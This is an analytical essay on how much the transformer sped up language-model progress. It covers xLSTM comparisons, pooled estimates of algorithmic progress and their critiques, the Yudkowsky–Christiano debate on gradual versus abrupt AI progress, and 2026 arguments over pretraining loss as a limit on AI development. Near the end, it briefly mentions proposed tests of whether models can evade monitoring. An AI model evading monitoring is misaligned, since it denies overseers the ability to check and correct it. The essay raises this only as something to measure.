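As in attention, each position has a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The layer adds the value to the matrix under its key, and later queries retrieve it. The forget gate $f_t$ makes old entries fade. Substituting each step into the next shows how close this is to attention:

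$$C_t q_t=\sum_{j=1}^{t}\left(\prod_{s=j+1}^{t}f_s\right)i_j\,(k_j^{\top}q_t)\,v_j$$

The result is a sum of earlier values, weighted by how well each key matches the query and how much has been forgotten since. The gates in mLSTM, unlike those in an ordinary LSTM, depend only on the current input, so the network can process many positions in parallel during training. When generating text, it can still update a fixed-size memory one token at a time.

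At equal compute, xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer across the whole range. Beck and colleagues also found that the best models of both kinds had about the same loss at the same size, but the best xLSTM for a given amount of compute was larger. Its recurrent layers needed less compute than self-attention on long texts, which left more for the rest of the network.

This advantage depends on the length of the context, which was 8,192 tokens in the main experiments. Attention between positions adds a fraction $n/(12d)$ to a transformer's arithmetic by Kaplan and colleagues' formula, where $n$ is the context length and $d$ the length of its vectors. With $d=1{,}024$, attention adds 67% at 8,192 tokens but only 4% at 512, the segment length used when a transformer first set the record on WikiText-103. A network like xLSTM would therefore have saved very little arithmetic on the benchmarks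 of 2018.

The comparison is also limited to loss, and models with similar losses can perform differently on other tasks, as the BiGS experiments showed on GLUE. Beck and colleagues trained both architectures with a recipe originally developed for xLSTM, which may have favored xLSTM. Several of the researchers work at NXAI, the company that develops it. But their study is far larger than the LSTM experiments, and it used a standard modern transformer.

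Both the LSTM and xLSTM summarize the past in a memory of fixed size, so that limitation alone can't explain the LSTM's shallow curve, at least for contexts of several thousand tokens. The more likely causes are features that xLSTM changed. It removed the step-by-step dependence on the previous hidden state, enlarged the memory, and alternated its recurrent layers with feed-forward layers like the transformer's. No experiment here tests these changes separately, so their individual effects are unknown.

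Researchers in 2017 did not have xLSTM, whose use of keys, queries and feed-forward layers draws heavily on the transformer. The plain LSTM, which most teams were using, scaled badly.

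## Statistical estimates from pooled results

Researchers can also estimate the transformer's effect by pooling results from hundreds of papers and fitting one equation to all of them. The main study of this kind found that the transformer saved about as much training compute as two years of ordinary progress. That figure is very uncertain, because the transformer arrived together with larger models, longer contexts and new tokenizers.

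*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 400 language models tested on Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 or WikiText-103. About 231 of them had the perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training text size that the analysis needed. Of these, 103 were transformers and most of the others were recurrent. The main fits use at most three models from any one paper and leave out models with a cache.

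The preprint appeared in March 2024. For the version presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year, Ho and colleagues rechecked the data and corrected errors, which changed most of the results. The ranges below are 95% intervals for the preprint and 90% intervals for the NeurIPS version, so their widths are not directly comparable.

| Estimate | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Time for required compute to halve, preferred equation | 8.4 months (4.5–14.3) | 6.1 months (3.3–11.3) |
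| The same, several equations combined | 7.8 months (1.5–17.6) | 7.5 months (1.7–22.5) |
| Reduction in loss from the transformer | 4.6% (3.0–7.0) | 5.4% (3.8–6.9) |
| Transformer's compute-equivalent gain at $10^{25}$ operations | 7.2 (3.3–45.7) | 9.6 (4.3–34.5) |
| The same at $10^{22}$ operations | 6.6 (3.2–28.2) | 8.4 (4.2–19.5) |
| Share of the gain from a 2016 LSTM to a 2018 transformer due to more parameters | 79.3% | 82.6% |

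### The augmented scaling law

The equation starts from a scaling law for transformers, in which loss depends on the number of parameters $N$ and the amount of training text $D$:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the floor that no model can get below. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods work like extra parameters and extra text. They replaced $N$ and $D$ with "effective" amounts that grow with the publication date $Y$:

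$$N_{\text{eff}}=N\,e^{g_N(Y-Y_0)},\qquad D_{\text{eff}}=D\,e^{g_D(Y-Y_0)}$$

If $g_D$ is 0.69, for example, a given amount of text is worth twice as much as it was a year earlier. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, so the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every

$$T=\frac{\ln 2}{g_N+g_D}\ \text{years}$$

The preprint's central estimates imply a $g_N$ of about 0.06 and a $g_D$ of about 0.90, which gives 8.7 months. The published 8.4 months is the median from refits to 100 random resamples of the data. The split between the two rates is very uncertain, because a higher value of one can offset a lower value of the other.

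Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its loss. Their preferred version gives each benchmark its own $A$ and $B$ but uses the same exponents and rates of progress for all three. It sets the floor $E$ to zero, because the data were too noisy to estimate it. Adding a floor changed the halving time only from 8.4 to 8.8 months.

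"Progress" in this equation means any improvement over time that parameters and text do not explain, including better data and longer training. $D$ counts each training text once, however many times a model passes through it. Baevski and Auli's WikiText-103 transformer made about 180 passes, and the equation counts any benefit from the repetition as progress. When Ho and colleagues instead counted every token seen in training, the estimated halving time fell from 6.1 months to 3.0 (range 0.9 to 22).

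### Testing for a break by year

To look for a speed-up, Ho and colleagues let the rate of progress change at the start of a chosen year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was always faster in the later period, but the difference was usually small and was very pronounced only for 2017. They did not consider this strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though they noted that the test lacked the statistical power to rule out a weaker one.

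The 2017 result is poor evidence about the transformer. The later period starts in January 2017, five months before the architecture was published, and the earliest decoder-only transformer in the data is Baevski and Auli's from September 2018. Most models from the first 20 months of that period therefore use other designs.

LSTMs also improved during those months. On Penn Treebank, better regularization and output layers lowered perplexity without a larger corpus or larger models, so the equation would attribute the whole improvement to better methods.

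A lasting speed-up from transformers should have shown up more clearly with a cutoff at the start of 2019 than with one at the start of 2017, but the difference at the 2019 cutoff was small. The sparse data from before 2017 also make the earlier rate uncertain, and trying five cutoffs raises the chance that one will stand out by chance alone.

### The transformer's estimated gain

The test by year looks for a change in the rate of progress. To estimate a one-time gain, Ho and colleagues added a term that lowers the predicted loss of every transformer by the same fraction $\delta$:

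$$L_{\text{transformer}}=(1-\delta)\left(\frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}\right)$$

The preprint's estimate of $\delta$ is 4.6%. Baevski and Auli's transformer had a perplexity of 20.5 on WikiText-103, or 3.02 in log-perplexity. Dividing this by $1 - \delta$, or 0.954, gives a log-perplexity of 3.17 (a perplexity of about 24) for a network of another type with the same size, data and date. On this estimate, the architecture accounts for 0.15 of the 0.35 by which this transformer improved on the best LSTM's log-perplexity, so most of the improvement came from something else.

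A 4.6% reduction in loss is worth a lot of compute because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. If loss is proportional to $C^{-a}$, the compute-equivalent gain is

$$G=(1-\delta)^{-1/a}$$

The preprint's gain of 7.2 corresponds to an exponent $a$ of about 0.024. Kaplan and colleagues measured about 0.048 in controlled experiments with transformers, and with that exponent the same 4.6% would correspond to a gain of only 2.7. The comparison is rough because fitting the equation with a different exponent would also change the 4.6%, but it shows that the estimated compute gain depends heavily on the exponent.

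Ho and colleagues converted the gain to years by comparing it with all algorithmic progress over nine years, which they put at a factor of about 20,000:

$$9\times\frac{\ln 7}{\ln 20{,}000}\approx1.8\text{ years}$$

The NeurIPS estimate of 9.6 corresponds to 2.1 years. The preprint's interval converts to a range of 1.1 to 3.5 years, which doesn't account for uncertainty in the overall rate. Some other versions of the equation gave much larger gains.

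The record scores on WikiText-103 gave a similar range, from 0.4 to 4.5 years. But those calculations include the benefit of larger models, which the pooled estimate is meant to exclude.

The published paper's results section gives the new interval of 4.3 to 34.5, but its summary still gives the preprint's range of 3 to 46.

Ho and colleagues also fitted the equation to only the language models without the transformer, to estimate how fast those were improving. This removed about half the data, and the interval for the halving time ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time would mean that methods were getting worse, so the fit can't show whether recurrent networks would have kept up the earlier pace.

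### How much of the improvement came from size

Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to estimate how much each cause contributed to the improvement from one model to another. The method adds the causes in every possible order and averages how much each one helps. Suppose perplexity falls from 50 to 20 because the second model is larger and uses better methods. Larger size alone would bring it to 27, and better methods alone to 42. Averaged over both orders, size accounts for 22.5 points of the 30-point drop and methods for 7.5.

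| Order | Gain from size | Gain from methods |
|---|---|---|
| Size first | 23 | 7 |
| Methods first | 22 | 8 |
| Average | 22.5 | 7.5 |

Size gets 75% of the credit and methods get 25%.

Baevski and Auli's 2018 transformer improved on a 2016 LSTM, and the preprint attributes 79.3% of that improvement to more parameters, 18.1% to better use of data, 2.7% to better use of parameters, and none to more text. The NeurIPS version attributes 82.6% to more parameters and 17.9% to better use of data.

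The equation behind these figures has terms for parameters, text and publication date, but none for the transformer. It can't be used to separate the effect of a new architecture from that of two years of better regularization, so the remaining fifth is not a measure of the transformer's contribution.

Parameter counts are also a poor measure of size on this benchmark. Adaptive inputs, for example, removed nearly half the parameters of Baevski and Auli's transformer and still lowered its perplexity.

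The transformer may be indirectly responsible for some of the gains attributed to model size, since parallel training made large models more practical. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the gain from the transformer could be too low for this reason.

In both versions of the paper, more parameters and more text account for an estimated 95% of the next gain, from the 2018 transformer to GPT-2. This fits the other evidence that GPT-2's records came mainly from scale.

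### The assumption of a constant gain

The transformer term assumes that the architecture lowers loss by the same percentage at every size, so the compute gain in the preprint is almost constant, rising only from 6.6 at $10^{22}$ operations to 7.2 at $10^{25}$. If transformers have a steeper scaling curve, as controlled experiments suggest, a single figure for the gain is misleading.

Ho and colleagues tested a version of the equation with separate exponents for transformers and other networks. Its average squared error on held-out models was 0.050, compared with 0.049 for the preferred version. The pooled data are evidently too noisy to show whether the exponents differ, so this result does not contradict the experiments.

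The choice makes a big difference at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted curves to the compute of leading 2023 models and found a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with an early form of the transformer. On a log scale, that was 72% of all the algorithmic progress they could account for, compared with 20% to 23% in the pooled estimates.

The pooled estimates of the transformer's gain, 7.2 and 9.6, are far below Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 77 for 2017, and their intervals don't include it. Gundlach and colleagues also write that the pooled study attributes a 60-fold gain to the transformer, close to their own figure, but neither version of the study makes that estimate. Both versions mention a factor of 61 only as Hernandez and Brown's result for translation.

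If the transformer's lead grows with scale, the equation would also attribute that growth to newer methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the eight-month halving time is mostly a result of this effect. It roughly estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, total less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year. An eight-month halving time implies a factor of 2.8 a year.

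### Other changes that came with the transformer

New methods and larger training runs usually arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues list this among the study's main limitations, and they describe a sharp rise in training compute around 2018 and 2019, when the first transformers entered the data. Epoch AI, where most of the researchers worked, also warned in a summary of the study that the equation can't reliably estimate the effect of any specific innovation.

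Tokenization changed at about the same time. Switching to word pieces lowered one LSTM's log-perplexity on Penn Treebank by 0.36, more than twice the effect of the transformer term in the WikiText-103 example. Ho and colleagues warned that the switch could exaggerate progress from about the time of GPT onward.

They added a term for vocabulary size, which changed the halving time only from 8.4 to 8.0 months. Most models tested on the same benchmark had similar vocabularies, so vocabulary size probably has little effect on the overall trend. But they did not report how the term affected their estimate of the transformer's gain, which is more vulnerable to vocabulary differences because many of the models that used word pieces were pretrained transformers.

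GPT-2's training data excluded Wikipedia, which probably made its WikiText scores worse. In a later experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a model's training data lowered its WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59.

About 13% of the models in Ho and colleagues' data had an advantage because they had trained on a benchmark's test set as well as its training set. When the researchers fitted the equation only to models that had trained on the training set but not the test set, they got a halving time of 5.7 months, close to the original 6.1.

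The equation doesn't control for context length either. According to a rough calculation in the preprint, the yearly drop in loss from longer contexts may have been 10% to 60% as large as the drop from all algorithmic progress. Longer context gave Transformer-XL much of its advantage on WikiText-103, so the transformer term probably includes some of this effect. Whether that is an error depends on the question being asked, since the ability to use distant text is one of the architecture's main benefits.

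### Selection bias

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected more generally that the equation assumes all models published at the same time are equally efficient. Some teams have better methods than others, and a team may decide how much data or compute to use after seeing how well its methods work in small experiments.

Whitfill simplified the problem to a case in which only the amount of data limits performance:

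$$\ln L=\ln B-\beta\ln D-\beta g\,(Y-Y_0)-\beta\varepsilon$$

Here $g$ is the true rate of progress and $\varepsilon$ is how far a team's methods are ahead of the average for that date. Because $\varepsilon$ does not appear in the pooled data, the fit attributes some of its effect to $D$. With enough data, the estimated exponent approaches

$$\hat\beta=\beta\left(1+\frac{\text{Cov}(\ln D,\varepsilon)}{V}\right)$$

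where $V$ is the variance of $\ln D$ after removing its trend over time. If teams with better methods use more data, the estimated exponent is too high and progress looks too slow. If they use less, the exponent is too low and progress looks too fast. Either is plausible. Skilled teams may also be good at collecting data, but a team with better methods might not need as much data to beat its competitors.

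The error could be large. Whitfill ran simulations using the real dates and dataset sizes, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much the teams' methods differ, and Whitfill cautions against taking their exact values seriously.

The data exponent is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the pooled estimate. From this, Whitfill first guessed that the study overstates the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the exponents, because by the formula above, a team with ten times as much data as others at the same date would need methods nearly eight times less efficient. Ho and colleagues offered a different explanation, that most models in their data fall in a range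 of compute where shallow and steep curves are hard to tell apart.

Ho has since called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He still thinks the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, because other ways of estimating this also give fast rates. But he now believes much of the measured progress came from better data and a few innovations whose benefits grow with scale.

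An exponent that is too low would also inflate the transformer's compute-equivalent gain, which depends on the same slope. Selection could affect the 4.6% itself. The teams that set the first word-level records with transformers also used new vocabulary layers and long training runs. The equation has no term for either, so its estimate of the transformer's effect includes part of theirs.

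## The dispute over what smooth curves show

In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both study the risks of AI, published a series of conversations about how suddenly very powerful AI would arrive. Yudkowsky expected abrupt jumps, while Christiano expected fast but mostly gradual change. The transformer was an obvious test case, and readers soon joined the argument about it in the comments.

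Ajeya Cotra, who took part, explained Christiano's view using the first airplane. The Wright brothers' flight was a leap in height flown, which hardly anyone was trying to improve. It had no immediate effect on the cost of travel per mile, which many people were trying to lower. Christiano expected gradual change in measures that many people were working to improve, such as record perplexity. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could have predicted the flight from trends in travel, but also expected most benchmark trends to hold, because researchers work to improve whatever the benchmarks measure. A smooth benchmark curve was therefore consistent with both views.

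### How smooth the Penn Treebank curve was

Matthew Barnett, who forecasts AI progress, argued that the effect of transformers is hard to see in benchmark data. Penn Treebank scores had improved fairly smoothly since at least 2014 and kept improving at about the same rate in late 2017 and 2018, when the first transformer language models were coming out. Barnett conceded that progress might have sped up after 2017 without showing in the data, which went back only to about 2013.

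The Penn Treebank curve was smooth, but LSTMs set all of the records in late 2017 and 2018, so it provides little evidence of what transformers could do.

Barnett also argued that GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, was only one or two years ahead of the trend. GPT-3 is a transformer with 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2, and its perplexity on Penn Treebank was 20.5. Its lead depends on which earlier models define the trend:

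| Trend, starting from the LSTM of September 2014 | Yearly fall in log-perplexity | Predicted, May 2020 | GPT-3's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the best recurrent model of November 2016 | 0.106 | 43.1 | 7.0 years |
| To GPT-2, February 2019 | 0.177 | 28.7 | 1.9 years |
| To BERT-Large-CAS, April 2019 | 0.200 | 25.2 | 1.0 years |

Barnett's figure is about right if large pretrained transformers count as ordinary progress. Counting them that way is reasonable for judging how surprising GPT-3 should have been to someone who had already seen GPT-2, but it is a poor way to judge whether pretrained transformers broke the older trend, because the baseline already includes them. The last row is also unreliable because BERT-Large-CAS predicted word pieces instead of words.

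### Whether progress needed the transformer

Gwern Branwen, a writer known for arguing that larger neural networks would keep gaining abilities, objected that a trend doesn't continue by itself. On this view, a straight line is the sum of many S-shaped curves, one for each innovation:

$$\text{total gain}(t)=\sum_i\frac{a_i}{1+e^{-(t-t_i)/w_i}}$$

Here $a_i$ is how much innovation $i$ eventually contributes, $t_i$ is the date when it has made half of that contribution, and $w_i$ sets how gradual the contribution is. If each innovation eventually lowers log-perplexity by 0.1 and a new one comes along every year, the total improvement grows by about 0.1 a year, in nearly a straight line, even though each innovation eventually stops adding to it.

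The argument about the transformer is largely about how much later progress depended on it. If all later innovations build on one that never arrives, progress stops. If the others don't depend on it, progress ends up one year behind but continues at the old rate.

The Penn Treebank results fit quite well with the view that progress came from innovations building on one another. The mixture of softmaxes, for example, lowered log-perplexity by 0.05, equal to about half a year of progress at the earlier rate. Without it, LSTM researchers would still have had their other techniques.

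One commenter thought that stacked innovations should sometimes produce visible jumps, because a powerful method that arrives independently of weaker ones should sometimes come first and leap far ahead of the trend. But the commenter suggested that a powerful method may also take longer to develop, so an early version would score below the record and go unnoticed. Something like this happened in language modeling, where researchers worked on transformers for more than a year before one set a record.

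Christiano did not count the switch from LSTMs to transformers as an abrupt jump, because the measured effect wasn't that big. He would have been surprised by a change that turned an algorithm that didn't scale into one that did. Gwern replied that the switch had done this. According to Gwern, there were basically no LSTMs with more than 100 million parameters, because they floundered beyond that size.

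That is an overstatement, because the record-setting LSTM of 2016 on One Billion Word had about a billion parameters, roughly 150 million of them outside its word tables. Gwern had better evidence about the slope of the scaling curves, citing an Amazon study of speech models that found exponents of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. Gwern calculated that the transformer's advantage would grow about 6.4-fold if compute increased 36,400-fold. The exponents that Gundlach and colleagues later measured for text give about 59-fold.

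The effect in translation is much less clear. A commenter checked a claimed 10- to 100-fold gain against the compute figures in the original transformer paper. The results ranged from no speed-up to more than 300-fold and differed widely between French and German. The highest figure appears to come from comparing the small transformer with an ensemble of eight convolutional models that translated better, so it is not a gain at equal quality.

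Christiano also discounted the example because, even if LSTMs did stop improving at 100 million parameters, researchers could discover this with little computing power and switch to another method. He thought it would be much more dangerous if a method stopped improving at $10^{25}$ operations when laboratories already had enough computing power for $10^{30}$, and a replacement more than ten times as efficient then appeared. Ability could rise very quickly because the unused computing power would already be available. Gwern answered that the longer the transformer had taken to arrive, the more unused computing power would have built up.

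### A world with only recurrent networks

Gwern also wrote that without transformers, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a recurrent "GPRNN-3", seen it fail, and stopped. In that scenario, other companies would have had no reason to build giant language models, and the field would have stayed with small recurrent networks. Gwern doubted that GPRNN-3 would even have matched GPT-2.

Gwern's doubt seems reasonable for a plain LSTM, based on a rough check against the curves from Gundlach and colleagues. With the roughly $3.1\times10^{23}$ operations used to train GPT-3, their LSTM would reach a loss about 1.06 above the floor. A transformer with older components would reach the same loss with only about $6\times10^{20}$ operations, or one five-hundredth as many. That is enough to train a network of GPT-2's size on about 65 billion tokens.

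However, the calculation goes about three million times beyond the compute of the largest LSTM actually trained. It also shows the LSTM still improving, with ten times as much compute lowering its reducible loss by 14%, compared with 19% for the transformer. A company might well have decided that the LSTM's gain was too small to justify the next training run, and this was an important part of Gwern's argument.

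Gwern thought one could tell "by simply looking" how the field would have progressed without transformers, since no better recurrent network had appeared. Christiano disagreed, because the answer depends on what researchers would have done instead. After 2017 they had little reason to improve the LSTM, so its lack of progress doesn't show what they would have achieved without transformers.

Christiano also asked exactly what Gwern's hypothetical history left out, since LSTMs with attention were already popular by 2017. Gwern could have meant that attention never caught on after researchers proposed it in 2014, or that they used it widely in translation but never considered self-attention. The first would have been a much bigger loss, but it has little to do with the 2017 paper.

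Christiano's side seems stronger. Two convolutional translation systems could process a whole text in parallel before the transformer appeared, so researchers were already working on the transformer's main practical advantage. Later networks that combined recurrence with a little attention did well on enwik8. Most of the successful alternatives borrowed something from the transformer, though, so they don't show how long researchers would have needed without it. Without the transformer, a delay in progress seems more likely than a permanent plateau, but nobody can say whether the delay would have lasted one year or five.

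In an exchange from about 2024, one participant claimed that language models had no continuous scaling laws before the transformer. Another pointed to the power laws that Hestness and colleagues had found for LSTMs in a study that didn't cite the transformer paper. Smooth scaling therefore didn't require the transformer, though the transformer's curve later proved steeper.

The same person argued that the transformer wasn't a single huge step from the LSTM, because attention was three years old and the 2017 paper combined several ideas. They thought a better example of a sudden change was neural networks replacing hand-designed translation systems from 2014 onward. Even that took about two years, because neural systems did not clearly win at the annual workshop until 2016.

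### From lower loss to new abilities

Gwern mainly objected that perplexity was the wrong thing to look at. GPT-3 mattered because of what it could do, such as picking up a new task from a few examples in its input. Nobody had predicted from the Penn Treebank curve that this ability would appear at GPT-3's size. Gwern listed other things that couldn't be predicted from the curve, including when a model could hack computers or how much money a small drop in loss would earn.

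Gwern made the point in bits per character, writing that you can't tell from a score of 0.80 on Penn Treebank why it should be useful when 0.90 is largely useless. Those numbers are close to the models' real scores. At 5.6 characters per word, GPT-2's perplexity converts to 0.92 bits per character and GPT-3's to 0.78.

Yudkowsky agreed, and said one could predict abilities from a smooth curve only after watching the same history on a few other planets. Christiano was willing to make gradualist predictions directly about benchmarks, jobs and revenue. If Yudkowsky thought those were the wrong measures, Christiano wanted to hear better ones.

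Gwern conceded only that perplexity could show when a model had reached human level. Barnett had tried to use it that way earlier in 2021, by extrapolating the records on eight benchmarks to 0.6 bits per character, the lower of Claude Shannon's two estimates of how unpredictable English is. One method of fitting the lines gave dates from November 2021 for WikiText-103 to November 2034 for character-level Penn Treebank. Barnett warned that the dates were very uncertain, and the 13-year spread supports this.

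Shannon's upper estimate, 1.3 bits per character, is even less useful as a threshold because the 2014 LSTM was already below it. That model's perplexity of 78.4 on Penn Treebank converts to about 1.12 bits per character, although the dataset's simplified text makes a low score easier to reach.

Barnett replied to Gwern that researchers do study how perplexity relates to other scores, and that the relationship is sometimes simple. Google's team found that the lower a chatbot's perplexity was, the more sensible and specific people rated its answers, and the relationship was almost linear. Barnett expected sharp jumps, such as the one in GPT-3's arithmetic, to be less common than smooth relationships. Barnett also found it suspicious that the smooth quantities were easy to measure while the supposedly jumpy ones were not.

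Another commenter answered that arithmetic is perfectly measurable. Accuracy at arithmetic may follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, but developers train only a few sizes, so a new model can be halfway up the curve even though the previous model's accuracy gave no sign of the rise.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If an answer has $k$ tokens and the model's average loss on them is $L$, the chance that the model produces exactly that answer when sampling is

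$$P=e^{-kL}$$

| Average loss on the answer | One-token answer | Ten-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 5.0% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% |

The loss falls in equal steps, but the chance of a correct ten-token answer rises more than fiftyfold. The rise has no real discontinuity, which supports Barnett, though someone who saw only the first and last rows would probably call it a sudden new ability. But predicting the rise requires knowing the loss on those particular answers. Penn Treebank is newspaper text with hardly any arithmetic, so Gwern is right that perplexity on it wouldn't have been enough.

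*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) examined five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and found that scores depend on the probabilities of the wrong choices as well as the right one. If a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20% but that of a wrong answer from 8% to 25%, its loss on the right answer improves, but it switches to the wrong answer.

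In the clearest example involving the transformer, Sun and Iyyer updated a 2003 network. It closed most of the perplexity gap to a transformer but failed almost completely on LAMBADA, which requires using a longer passage. Models with similar average loss can differ greatly in particular abilities, and here the difference came mainly from the architecture.

Commercial use raised the same problem. One commenter suggested that a chart of revenue from language models would have stayed near zero until GPT-3 and then risen sharply. Barnett replied that every product goes from no revenue to some revenue, and that growth after that point would probably be smooth. The commenter mostly agreed, but said that no one could have used Penn Treebank to predict when the first sale would come.

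### Loss as a measure in 2026

The argument returned five years later, when OpenAI published its loss data. Pachocki wrote that most AI methods use an intelligence that comes from training a network to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. On that view, loss measures the source of a model's abilities. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI linked a log-perplexity of about 0.76 to a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and it expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70.

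Yudkowsky responded, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Gwern raised the same objection in 2021, and OpenAI's figures don't answer it, since the link to mathematics was made after the fact. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 was made in advance, but "transformative capabilities" is too vague to test properly.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who had led the 2020 scaling study, replied to Pachocki in December 2026. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan saw problems with using loss as a limit on AI development, mainly that it doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining.

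Faisal (2026) reports the numbers behind this argument in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses.

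GPT-4.5 shows that loss still matters. It scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, and neither was a reasoning model. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, and it could lead companies to train smaller base models with more reinforcement learning. Kaplan would rather combine a capability score with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

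The Epoch index also sped up in 2024, while OpenAI's loss hardly changed except with GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from its work after pretraining.

The transformer's early records didn't involve reinforcement learning of this kind, so Kaplan's examples don't bear directly on 2017 to 2019. The closest equivalent is fine-tuning, where models with similar losses could also differ in ability. In the BiGS experiments, for example, two state-space networks with similar pretraining losses differed by about six points on GLUE.

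Equal gains in a capability score may not be equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, compares the Epoch index to IQ, where a gain from 85 to 100 is not the same increase in intelligence as a gain from 115 to 130. It likens log-loss to reaction time, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly. If so, a straight line in log-perplexity doesn't imply that ability grew steadily, nor does a bend imply that it changed suddenly.
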